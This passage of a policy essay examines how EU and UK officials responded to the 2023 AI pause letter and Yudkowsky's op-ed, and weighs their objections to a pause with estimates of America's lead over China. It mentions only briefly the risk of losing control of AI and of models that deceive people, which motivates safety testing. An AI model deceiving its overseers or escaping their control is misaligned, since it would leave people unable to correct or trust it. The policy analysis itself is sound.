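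Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, was blunter in June. He said "now is not the time to press the pause button" in an interview that the Commission reissued as Breton (2023), *Artificial intelligence*. He named neither the letter nor the op-ed, though the phrase sounds like an answer to the letter. He defended the AI Act partly on commercial grounds, arguing that clear rules would give European start-ups the legal certainty they needed to innovate.

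Neither commissioner thought the law would arrive in time. Vestager said in May that the Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which she called "obviously way too late" (The New Daily, 2023). Breton expected it to apply in 2026 and proposed a voluntary "AI Pact" under which companies would prepare for the rules early. Both accepted something close to the institute's premise that the technology was moving faster than the rules for it. But they wanted to speed up the rules and rely on companies' promises in the meantime, rather than slow the technology until the rules caught up, as the institute wanted.

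Von der Leyen's spokesperson had no immediate comment on the MEPs' letter, according to The Jerusalem Post. When von der Leyen herself raised warnings about AI in September, she quoted the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 instead of the pause letter.

In the French National Assembly, the Socialist deputy Hervé Saulignac asked the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, about France's AI strategy, then revealed that ChatGPT had written the question (Assemblée nationale, *Intelligence artificielle*, 5 April). Saulignac pointed out that the chatbot had left out safety, liberty, democracy and threats to civilisation. He called the pause that some technology leaders wanted "absolutely illusory" because he thought private companies had no interest in slowing their "mad race". He also found the EU's legislation too slow and wanted a regulator set up very quickly. Barrot answered that Europe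 would soon be the first democracy with a legal framework for AI, and did not comment on the pause. Another deputy, Jean-Philippe Ardouin, cited the six-month moratorium in a written question, but asked the government to protect internet users, especially young ones.

That spring, Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT over possible breaches of privacy law, as Fox News noted. The block applied to people in Italy using a finished product and did not affect training. Its legal grounds were unrelated to the pause letter or the op-ed.

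### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The MEPs' promise about foundation models was the part of their letter with the most legal weight. Judging by the drafting history, the pause letter probably did not produce the rules that followed, even though Parliament's plans became public within weeks of it.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems mainly by intended use. A program for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, while most chatbots only had to make clear that they were machines. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because their makers may not know what customers will use them for. National governments tried to fix the problem in their common position of December 2022, which they had negotiated before ChatGPT came out. The position would have required general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk use to meet some of the high-risk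 requirements, with the details left for later. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for the Act to cover such systems well before it published the pause letter.

Tudorache and Benifei circulated a first draft of obligations for makers of general-purpose AI on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4 and two weeks before the letter. By 13 April, Parliament's negotiators were rejecting a moratorium but planning to add general-purpose AI to the Act, according to Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023). Besides the institute, other prominent AI experts had just urged the EU to widen the law, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). Parliament also postponed a key committee vote that month after a meeting about the disruption ChatGPT had caused, Fox News reported.

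A leaked version of Parliament's text went further than the governments had. Pegah Maham of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, who hosted Tegmark in Berlin, said it would require makers of foundation models to test for and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with the help of independent experts. They would also have to document any risks they could not remove. These duties would apply however a company trained or distributed its model. Maham pointed out that the Future of Life Institute's policy paper of 12 April also recommended outside audits, and Tegmark welcomed the overlap.

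| Date | Step | Treatment of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No dedicated rules; duties depend on the intended use |
| December 2022 | National governments' position | Some high-risk requirements, with details to follow |
| 14 March 2023 | Draft by Tudorache and Benifei | First obligations for the makers of such systems |
| 29 March 2023 | Pause letter and Time op-ed | |
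| April 2023 | Leaked parliamentary text | Risk testing with independent experts; records of remaining risks |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for all foundation models, with extra transparency for generative ones |
| 2024 | Final Act | Documentation for nearly all models; safety duties for the most powerful |

The letter may have stiffened Parliament's position or made it easier to defend. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, and a more relaxed public mood might have helped them succeed. But Parliament had begun moving toward binding rules before the letter was published. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) correctly listed the EU's tougher approach among developments "since then", without giving a cause.

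The final Act came into force in August 2024. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Some open models are exempt from part of this. The Act places further duties on makers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one of these. Their makers must notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. One of the Act's introductory recitals includes difficulty in keeping a model under human control among the risks to consider.

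The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order and half of what Epoch estimates was used to train GPT-4. The Act therefore covers GPT-4, whereas the institute's pause applied only to more powerful models. The Act's consequences are much milder than a pause, though. A company that exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and take a set of safety measures, and it can keep training. The Commission can have a dangerous model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, but the general-purpose rules give it no power to halt a training run. Europe did not adopt the pause, but it had adopted many of the institute's other recommendations, in most cases more firmly than Washington.

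By 2025, European business leaders wanted the EU to pause the AI Act because they feared falling behind. Olson (2025) described this reversal of the earlier calls to pause AI development in *Europe's AI Law Needs a Smart Pause, Not a Stop*. In July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "There is no pause," as Foo (2025) reported in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

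### Britain's white paper and the first ministerial answers

The UK government published its plan for AI, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on the same day as the pause letter and the op-ed, so the plan shows the government's position before it could respond to either. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that the government did not initially intend to introduce new legislation, and that rushing to legislate could place undue burdens on businesses. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including fairness and accountability, which would have no legal force at first. The government would regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and would not create a new AI regulator. Donelan presented the freedom to take this approach as a benefit of having left the EU.

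The plan did include a central team to monitor risks across the economy. Donelan (2023), *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, also announced a taskforce on foundation models, although its stated aim was to build up Britain's own capability. The government had therefore outlined two parts of what later looked like Britain's turn towards AI safety by the time the letter appeared.

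Within a day of the letter's publication, a parliamentarian submitted a written question asking the government to respond to it. The technology minister Paul Scully answered on 17 April, the same day as the MEPs' letter. His reply, republished on the Parallel Parliament website in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), names the letter and is probably the clearest official British reaction to it, but he did not say whether the government would support a pause.

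Scully began with reasons to discount the letter. He said people had questioned whether some of the signatures were genuine, with reason, since the institute had removed several forged ones. He also said that some researchers whose work the letter cited had apparently raised concerns about it, and that it was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". The institute did address its main demand to laboratories, but it also wrote that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

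Scully then claimed that the government was already doing much of what the letter asked. He described the white paper's plan for a team of experts to monitor future risks as "aligned with the calls to action in FLI's letter", and Britain's work on technical standards as in line with the letter's shared safety protocols. There was some overlap, but the institute had also asked for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, legal liability for harm and oversight of powerful systems, and the white paper had just ruled out a new regulator and put off new law. Like Jean-Pierre at the White House, Scully pointed to an existing document that didn't deal with the main demand.

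Another question asked the Foreign Office what the government would do at the United Nations Security Council to pause advanced AI for six months. The answer, which Parallel Parliament carries under the same title, repeated that the letter was not aimed at any government and endorsed a "collaborative approach" with other countries. It did not otherwise address the Security Council or the pause. Britain brought AI to the Council three months later, when the foreign secretary chaired its first briefing on the subject, but used the briefing to urge countries to work together on AI's opportunities and risks.

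Tom Tugendhat, Britain's security minister, gave the plainest rejection in his *Security Minister CYBERUK speech* at a cybersecurity conference in Belfast on 20 April. He said that, given the stakes, anyone could understand why some people wanted to stop AI development "altogether", but that the genie would not go back in the bottle and nobody could "write laws against maths". He also pointed to Russia's interest in AI and called China a strong rival.

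Tugendhat named neither the letter nor Yudkowsky's op-ed. City A.M.'s *'Genie won't go back in the bottle' on artificial intelligence* connected his remarks with the letter, which Musk had signed. That was the obvious guess, but a call to stop "altogether" is closer to the op-ed. Strictly, he was rejecting something neither had proposed, because the institute wanted to stop only the most powerful models and even Yudkowsky would have allowed training below his computing cap.

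In the same passage, three weeks after the two texts came out, Tugendhat, the British security minister, took seriously the prospect of AI that matches or exceeds people in every area. He said it was essential to be confident, before anyone built it, that people could control it and align it with their values. He wanted a "national mission" to solve that problem, rather than an attempt like King Canute's to hold back the inevitable. Much of this was Yudkowsky's own agenda before he gave up on solving the problem in time. Tugendhat shared the two texts' concern about extreme risks from AI but disagreed with them about whether to stop.

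Liz Kendall, who became technology secretary in 2025, also rejected a pause. She said it would let other nations exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage, according to the campaign group PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*. The group replied that it wanted an international agreement and had never asked Britain to stop alone.

### From Hogarth's essay to Bletchley

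Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the Financial Times on 13 April 2023. On 18 June the British government made him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers who had avoided the question of a pause or rejected the idea gave an influential job to someone who had publicly called for AI development to slow down. It presumably helped that he was an investor and had a constructive research programme to offer.

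On 24 May, between the essay and the appointment, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of the leading laboratories at Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a joint statement, the laboratory heads and the government said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The statement didn't mention the pause letter or the op-ed. The white paper's foreword, eight weeks earlier, had mentioned physical harm, national security and mental health.

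The laboratory chiefs are at least as likely a source of that change as the two texts. All three would sign the one-sentence extinction statement six days later, and the prime minister could learn what worried them directly at their evening meeting. The letter may have helped to make such a meeting seem urgent, but officials did not credit it with that in their statements around the meeting.

Sunak announced in June that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn. Later that month, Lord Harries asked in the House of Lords what the government was doing to reach a global agreement on advanced AI. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, pointed to the summit (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The twelve MEPs had wanted a summit, which the pause letter had not asked for, and had hoped von der Leyen and Biden would convene it.

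For a short while, stricter rules looked possible. Sunak gave evidence to a committee of senior MPs on 4 July, and a written question soon afterwards cited his evidence and asked what the technology department was doing to implement the "reporting" and "licensing" of large training runs. The institute had been asking for such controls since April. Scully's reply to the question, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), led with the need for the right guardrails and the "proportionate" framework the government already had.

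The Lords debated advanced AI at length on 24 July. Lord Ravensdale, an engineer, opened the debate. He thought there had been "much hyperbole" about the risks but still wanted the government to prepare for the worst cases, an approach the economist Martin Weitzman had advocated for climate change. He thought events had partly overtaken the white paper and that ministers appeared to be rethinking it. He also illustrated how little the British state could do by itself, saying its planned supercomputing power would let it train one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI did.

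In his reply, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), Camrose mentioned the possibility that superintelligence could endanger humanity and said the white paper's central team would monitor existential risks. He noted the "stark warnings from AI pioneers", "however uncertain they may be", without saying which warnings he meant. The idea of a pause came up once more when Ravensdale, in his closing speech, quoted his eight-year-old son as saying, "We should stop inventing it, Daddy."

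Elsewhere in the Lords, Lord Skidelsky cited the pause letter by name, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He described it as a call for a government-imposed moratorium on anything more powerful than ChatGPT, which overstated both the government's role and the range of systems covered.

The House of Commons science committee published an interim report on AI at the end of August. The report listed twelve challenges for AI governance, including bias and copyright, with the existential challenge last. According to Computer Weekly, the committee warned that Britain could be "left behind" by other countries' laws. It called for an AI bill in the King's Speech that November, but the government did not introduce one.

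Ministers talked about extreme risk much more that autumn. In September the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that the summit would address the danger of "losing control of the machines" (LBC, *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines*, 2023). Sunak gave a speech on 26 October to accompany the release of the government's own analysis of the risks, and called the release a "highly unusual step" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). These speeches differed from the white paper at least in tone, and possibly in policy. The letter had also warned about loss of control, but by then so had the heads of the AI laboratories, Hinton and the government's own advisers.

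The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not call for a pause or mention the letter or the op-ed. Leading companies agreed that governments could help test new models before release. Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute.

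A week later, Donelan told the Commons that the summit had been "a turning point in our history" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Greg Clark, who chaired the science committee, pressed her on why there was still no law for the most advanced AI. She answered that a law would have taken about a year and "we don't have a year to wait", because the next models would come out within six months (The Inverness Courier, *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*). This is a decent argument for getting voluntary tests quickly, but it is also roughly the argument for a pause, which would have given Parliament time to pass a law. Donelan favoured the tests, and in December she told Clark's committee that the government would not legislate until the timing was right.

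The British government kept to the white paper's main decision, not to legislate for the time being, through Hogarth's appointment, the summit and the talk of losing control of AI. It had changed its priorities and built a new institution, but had placed no new legal duties on companies training powerful models.

### The House of Lords committee

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which spent the second half of 2023 investigating large language models, thought the government was already focusing too much on extreme risks. Its chair, the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell, said in the July debate that she wanted the inquiry to separate hype from reality, and warned against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract people from present opportunities and risks. She was suspicious of both the "rosy outlook" of technology firms and "doom-saying about the imminent collapse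 of civilisation", and she worried that a few companies would end up with all the power.

She didn't say who the doom-sayers were. She may have had the letter in mind, since it had warned of losing control of "our civilization", but by July she could have meant many others.

The committee went on to hold at least thirteen evidence sessions. Camrose appeared on 28 November, according to the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The committee reported on 2 February 2024 and found apocalyptic concerns about human existence exaggerated. It considered existential risks almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It thought the government had focused too narrowly on high-stakes safety and asked it to give more attention to the economic opportunities and to nearer problems such as cybercrime, disinformation and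 the use of copyrighted work to train models.

This was a considered judgement after months of testimony, and it deserves more weight than an MP's remark to a reporter. But Stowell had described the danger of distraction in very similar terms before the committee heard its witnesses, so the evidence alone can't explain its conclusion. The forecast is also narrower than the word "exaggerated" suggests. Yudkowsky's case for a shutdown rested partly on the claim that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years. If he was right, a danger ten years away would leave too little time for that work.

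The peers were also more worried about powerful models than the headline finding implied. They thought a catastrophe short of extinction was unlikely within three years but possible, and they wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. The testing agreement that Donelan had called "monumental" in November was voluntary, and the peers wrote that relying on voluntary commitments from a few companies would be naive.

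## What reasons did officials give against a pause, and do they hold?

Most officials who rejected a pause in 2023 said that China would carry on. Some also said that nobody could verify or enforce a pause, that six months was too short to write rules, that work on safety and standards would stop too, or that their country would give up too much. The strength of these reasons depends a lot on which proposal they are meant to answer. The Future of Life Institute wanted a few companies to stop one kind of training for six months. Yudkowsky wanted states to stop it everywhere, with no end date and by force if necessary. Reporters and senators nearly always asked about the institute's pause, but many of the answers were better objections to Yudkowsky's shutdown.

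In the Technical University of Munich's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), Urs Gasser, who studies technology governance there, also said that such a moratorium would be impossible to enforce globally. That is a serious problem for a treaty, but the Future of Life Institute wanted governments to step in only if the companies failed to stop by themselves. It also stressed that only "a very small pool of actors" could train anything above GPT-4. In March 2023 nearly all of them were American or, like Google DeepMind in London, American-owned.

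### China would carry on

This objection would apply even if Chinese leaders feared accidents as much as anyone. They would still gain by continuing their work while American laboratories paused, and they couldn't be sure that the Americans had really stopped. If somebody is going to build the dangerous system anyway, an American pause only changes who builds it.

The Future of Life Institute gave two answers to the objection that a pause would let other countries catch up with the United States. One was that nobody "wins" by developing a system too unpredictable to control. This persuades only people who already expect the next models to be uncontrollable, not officials who expect a better chatbot or targeting system. The other was that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, which we can check because it is a claim about the size of the American lead.

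Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said in early 2024 that China was at least two years behind in generative AI. A writer for Fortune (2024) agreed after touring a big AI conference in Shanghai that summer. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds a smaller lead. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These comparisons use release dates, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so the American lead in March 2023 was probably longer than the gap between releases. The institute was probably right about a six-month pause, but if the lead was close to Epoch's average, it was only a month longer than the pause.

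Rounds's numbers were further off. He had told Fox News that a pause could put the United States six months to a year behind. A six-month pause would leave the country six months behind China only if the two had started level, and a year behind only if China had already been six months ahead. He may have meant behind where the United States would otherwise have been, but any pause would have that effect, whether or not it put the country behind China.

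China was also restricting generative AI. Sankar had used this as a reason not to pause, and Fox News quoted him as saying that Chinese models "must not enable the overthrow of the state". But these restrictions also slowed Chinese companies. Draft rules of April 2023 required a security assessment before a company offered a chatbot to the public, and Baidu, which had unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March, opened it to everyone only at the end of August. The final rules took effect that month and exempted developers who did not offer their models to the public. China was therefore regulating the release of models, as Biden wanted to, but not their training. Its rules gave the United States some time but did not indicate that China would join a pause.

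Advocates had a stronger reply, based on the supply of chips. Nvidia, an American company, designed most of the chips used to train large models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured them, and only the Dutch company ASML sold the machines needed to make the most advanced ones. The United States had restricted exports to China since October 2022. An official who trusted those restrictions had less reason to fear a pause, because Chinese laboratories would lack the chips to exploit it. But the restrictions had a large loophole. Until October 2023, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower links between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a very good model on about 2,000 H800s.

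China was still short of computing power. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", above all in making its own AI chips. Epoch AI found that in one year the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

### What a pause would do to the lead

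The lead, L, is the number of months the nearest rival needs to reach the leader's present level. If the leader pauses for P months while the rival continues at its usual speed, the lead at the end of the pause is L − P months. A negative number means the rival is ahead.

There is no agreed estimate of L. One of the better documented estimates comes from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April (CAISI, 2026). CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it estimates both with a statistical fit. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included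 some that weren't public.

Then the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. American policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have collapsed. The lowest estimate of the remaining gap, a couple of weeks, appears in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which draws on a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the gap was six months and thought it was at least four.

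Hacking tests supported the larger estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

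Part of the disagreement is about how to define the lag. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, laboratories release models at intervals, so a rival's model usually falls between two of the leader's in capability. Britain's AI Security Institute placed DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking skills between those of GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. In April, the lag was therefore about eight months measured against GPT-5 and about five measured against Claude Opus 4.5.

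| Lead before the pause, in months | Where the figure comes from | Lead after a 3-month pause | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lowest estimate for July 2026, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | −2.5 | −5.5 | −11.5 |
| 4 | Smallest gap since 2023, from Epoch AI | 1 | −2 | −8 |
| 7 | Average gap since 2023, from Epoch AI | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| 8 | April 2026, from CAISI | 5 | 2 | −4 |
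| 14 | Largest gap since 2023, from Epoch AI | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 24 | Tsai's estimate of early 2024, in Fortune | 21 | 18 | 12 |

On most of these figures, it seems the United States could pause alone for six months without losing its lead, but not for a year. But the table assumes that the rival's speed stays the same when the leader stops, and there are good reasons to doubt this. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that officials should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips, people and data from what the laboratories get from American sources.

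If the rival runs at a fraction r of its usual speed during a pause of P months, a lead of L months shrinks to L − rP. If half the rival's progress came from American models and that help stopped immediately, r would be 0.5, and a six-month pause would shorten the lead by only three months.

One form of help is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. The Decoder reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In *America First*, mtslive considers whether the United States could slow down alone, since laboratories that borrow from American models would then slow down too. But a rival seven months behind could keep learning from the leader's existing models until it caught up with them, so r would start near 1 and fall later.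 A rival that only imitated the leader could close the gap but not overtake it. The negative numbers in the table are therefore less certain than the positive ones.

Published research works in much the same way. Under the pause letter, laboratories could still have done and published research, and their publications would have kept r high.

If a rival steals the weights of the leader's best model, the rival's lag, L, falls close to zero, whether or not anyone has paused. This is why Matheny saw better security as the strongest argument for a pause.

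China's access to chips can raise or lower r. If China obtained many more chips during a pause, r might be 1.5, and a six-month pause would turn a seven-month US lead into a two-month deficit. If Washington closed the loopholes, r would fall. Anthropic wants Washington to tighten export controls and stop distillation, and expects a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it does. A lead that long would survive a six-month pause under any assumption in the table. However, Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and so has an interest in the policy.

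During a pause, the leader's engineers would also keep improving their methods and its owners would keep buying chips, so it could resume at a faster pace than before. This means that L − P slightly understates the lead that the pausing side would keep, and that a six-month pause would delay the most powerful systems by less than six months.

### Nobody could verify or enforce it

A training run looks much like any other work in a data centre from the outside. A government could cheat on a pause by training a model in a military facility, or by telling inspectors that the machines were serving customers. Matheny called a verifiable international agreement "close to impossible", and an expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

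The usual reply is that the largest runs are too big to hide. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip of the period, can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in theory. At a realistic third of that speed, the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 would have taken about 26,000 chips three months, and the chips alone would have drawn about ten megawatts. Officials could find a site like that from its power supply and Nvidia's sales records, but they would still have to get inside to learn what the machines were doing.

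Hiding a run also gets easier over time, because engineers learn to do more with fewer operations. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of GPT-4's total, and scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. A limit fixed at GPT-4's level would have allowed it. This hardly matters for a six-month pause, but it would make a fixed limit useless over ten years. Yudkowsky wanted the limit to fall over time for this reason, but each reduction would have extended the ban to smaller and more numerous sites, which inspectors would also have had to find. The objection is therefore stronger against longer halts, and strongest against his proposal.

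This objection is much weaker against a voluntary pause among a few companies. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* reports Sankar's view that a pause would be hard to carry out at home as well as abroad. But American companies rent or own known data centres, have employees who can reveal what they are doing, and can let auditors in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. He took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Nothing technical prevented OpenAI or Google from doing the same in 2023.

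The companies did face a legal problem that the officials hardly mentioned. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. This is a fair objection to a purely voluntary pause, but governments could have removed it.

### Six months was too short

Obernolte called a halt arbitrary, Sankar doubted that it would change anything, and Gasser thought nobody could put the proposed regulations in place within six months. They were right about legislation, as the Future of Life Institute had conceded in its FAQ. When the six months ran out in September 2023, the institute could point to congressional hearings, White House meetings and a tougher draft of the EU's law, but no government had put a binding rule on frontier training into force. Biden's reporting requirements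 came in October, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 28 months after the letter.

The institute had also asked the laboratories to write shared safety protocols, and six months was less absurd for that task. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the institute marked the end of the six months. The policy required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The policy covered only one company and needed no outside approval, so it fell well short of what the institute wanted. But it shows that a laboratory could write a serious protocol in about the time allowed, even without pausing.

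Most officials who called six months too short were arguing for no pause at all, although their objection supports a longer pause just as well. A longer pause would have reduced America's lead over China further. Anyone who thought that rules would take two years and that America was seven months ahead had good reason to reject a pause by the United States alone, but also had reason to want one that China joined.

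Amodei later put the objection better than the officials had. He thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because laboratories could not have done much with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought models had become worth studying, and he wanted to slow development by no more than the American lead allowed.

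His argument is convincing for research on how models misbehave. It is less convincing for laws, inspection bodies and computer security, which governments and companies could have started on in 2023 without a more dangerous model to study. He also ran one of the companies that would have had to stop.

### Safety work would stop too

Lospinoso warned that a pause would take away the United States' say over ethics and norms. This warning rests on the reasonable idea that people learn to make a technology safe by working on it, and that the companies with the best products have the most influence over everyone's standards.

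The institute had already answered much of this in the letter, where it said it wanted laboratories to refocus on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, also stressed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that the signatories wanted "merely a stepping back" from ever-larger models. OpenAI would have kept selling and repairing GPT-4, then the best model in the world. It is hard to see how the United States could have lost its influence over standards in six months while its companies still sold the leading product.

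The objection is stronger against the Time op-ed. Yudkowsky wanted to shut down all the large clusters, and researchers who study the biggest models need some of that computing power. He would presumably answer that he had no confidence in safety work that requires people to keep building dangerous systems. That answer depends on his estimate of the danger, which few officials shared.

### The benefits were too large to delay

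Officials seldom estimated how large the benefits delayed by a pause would be. Sherman and Martell talked about military advantage, and Donelan and Breton about business. Amodei made the humanitarian case in 2026. He expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and wrote that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Even a short delay would seriously harm people in that position.

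The loss of AI's benefits is a much stronger objection to a shutdown than to a six-month pause. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that advanced AI would bring steady benefits for 50 years and that a disaster would wipe them all out. A six-month delay would give up one per cent of the benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. A 30-year halt, which is how long Yudkowsky thought the safety work might take, would give up 60 per cent. Even if it removed the danger completely, it would be worthwhile only to someone who put the chance of disaster above 60 per cent. The calculation leaves out the lives a disaster would take, which strengthen the case for delay, and the patients who would die waiting, which weaken it. Yudkowsky thought disaster close to certain, so his proposal was justified on his own estimate. Most officials thought disaster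 very unlikely, and given that view, the benefits were a good reason to reject a shutdown but only a moderate reason to reject the pause.

### What the laboratories did between March and September 2023

No company announced a pause. Six months after the letter, Semafor's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* reported that companies and consumers had instead adopted AI faster. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from pausing, and that he hadn't expected the letter to make them stop.

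OpenAI nevertheless did something close to what the institute had asked, apparently for its own reasons. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't "for some time". In his Senate testimony on 16 May, he said it had no plans to start in the next six months, a period ending in mid-November. That month he told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. Nobody outside the company checked any of this, and OpenAI could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 under another name.

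Google almost certainly did train such a system. On 10 May it announced that it was training a model called Gemini. In December it presented the largest version, which it said beat the best previous results on 30 of 32 academic benchmarks. Rough outside estimates put that version's training at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice GPT-4's total. Google has not published the dates of the training run, but much of it probably fell within the six months.

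The other laboratories were still catching up. Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2 in July, but neither model matched GPT-4. Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

OpenAI went months without training GPT-5, and no Chinese company overtook it. This is only weak evidence that a pause would have been safe, because Google kept working at the frontier and OpenAI kept improving GPT-4. But it counts against the idea, common in Washington that spring, that China would take the lead if the leading American laboratory delayed its next big model by half a year.

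## What did commentators make of the calls?

A day after the pause letter came out, Meyer (2023) sorted the many objections to it into five kinds in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. The critics disagreed with one another about as much as with the Future of Life Institute. Some thought AI was much weaker than the institute supposed and wanted governments to be tougher on the companies selling it. Others thought AI was too useful to delay. Nearly all of them wrote about the letter and ignored Yudkowsky's op-ed.

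### The ethics researchers

The most awkward criticism came from people the institute had cited. The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a joint reply published on 31 March, the four agreed with several of the institute's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

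Some critics said the letter exaggerated. They argued that its "powerful digital minds" were imaginary, and that talk of minds leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine instead of its makers. They also said the letter distracted from companies that were already exploiting workers and centralising power. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, sums up their position and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

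In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, objected instead that the danger did not depend on human-level machines. She had argued that AI already in use could make nuclear war or climate change worse by influencing people's decisions.

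Tegmark told Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". That rule is reasonable, but it doesn't justify this citation, because the sentence was about the risks of "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", which the four deny anyone has built.

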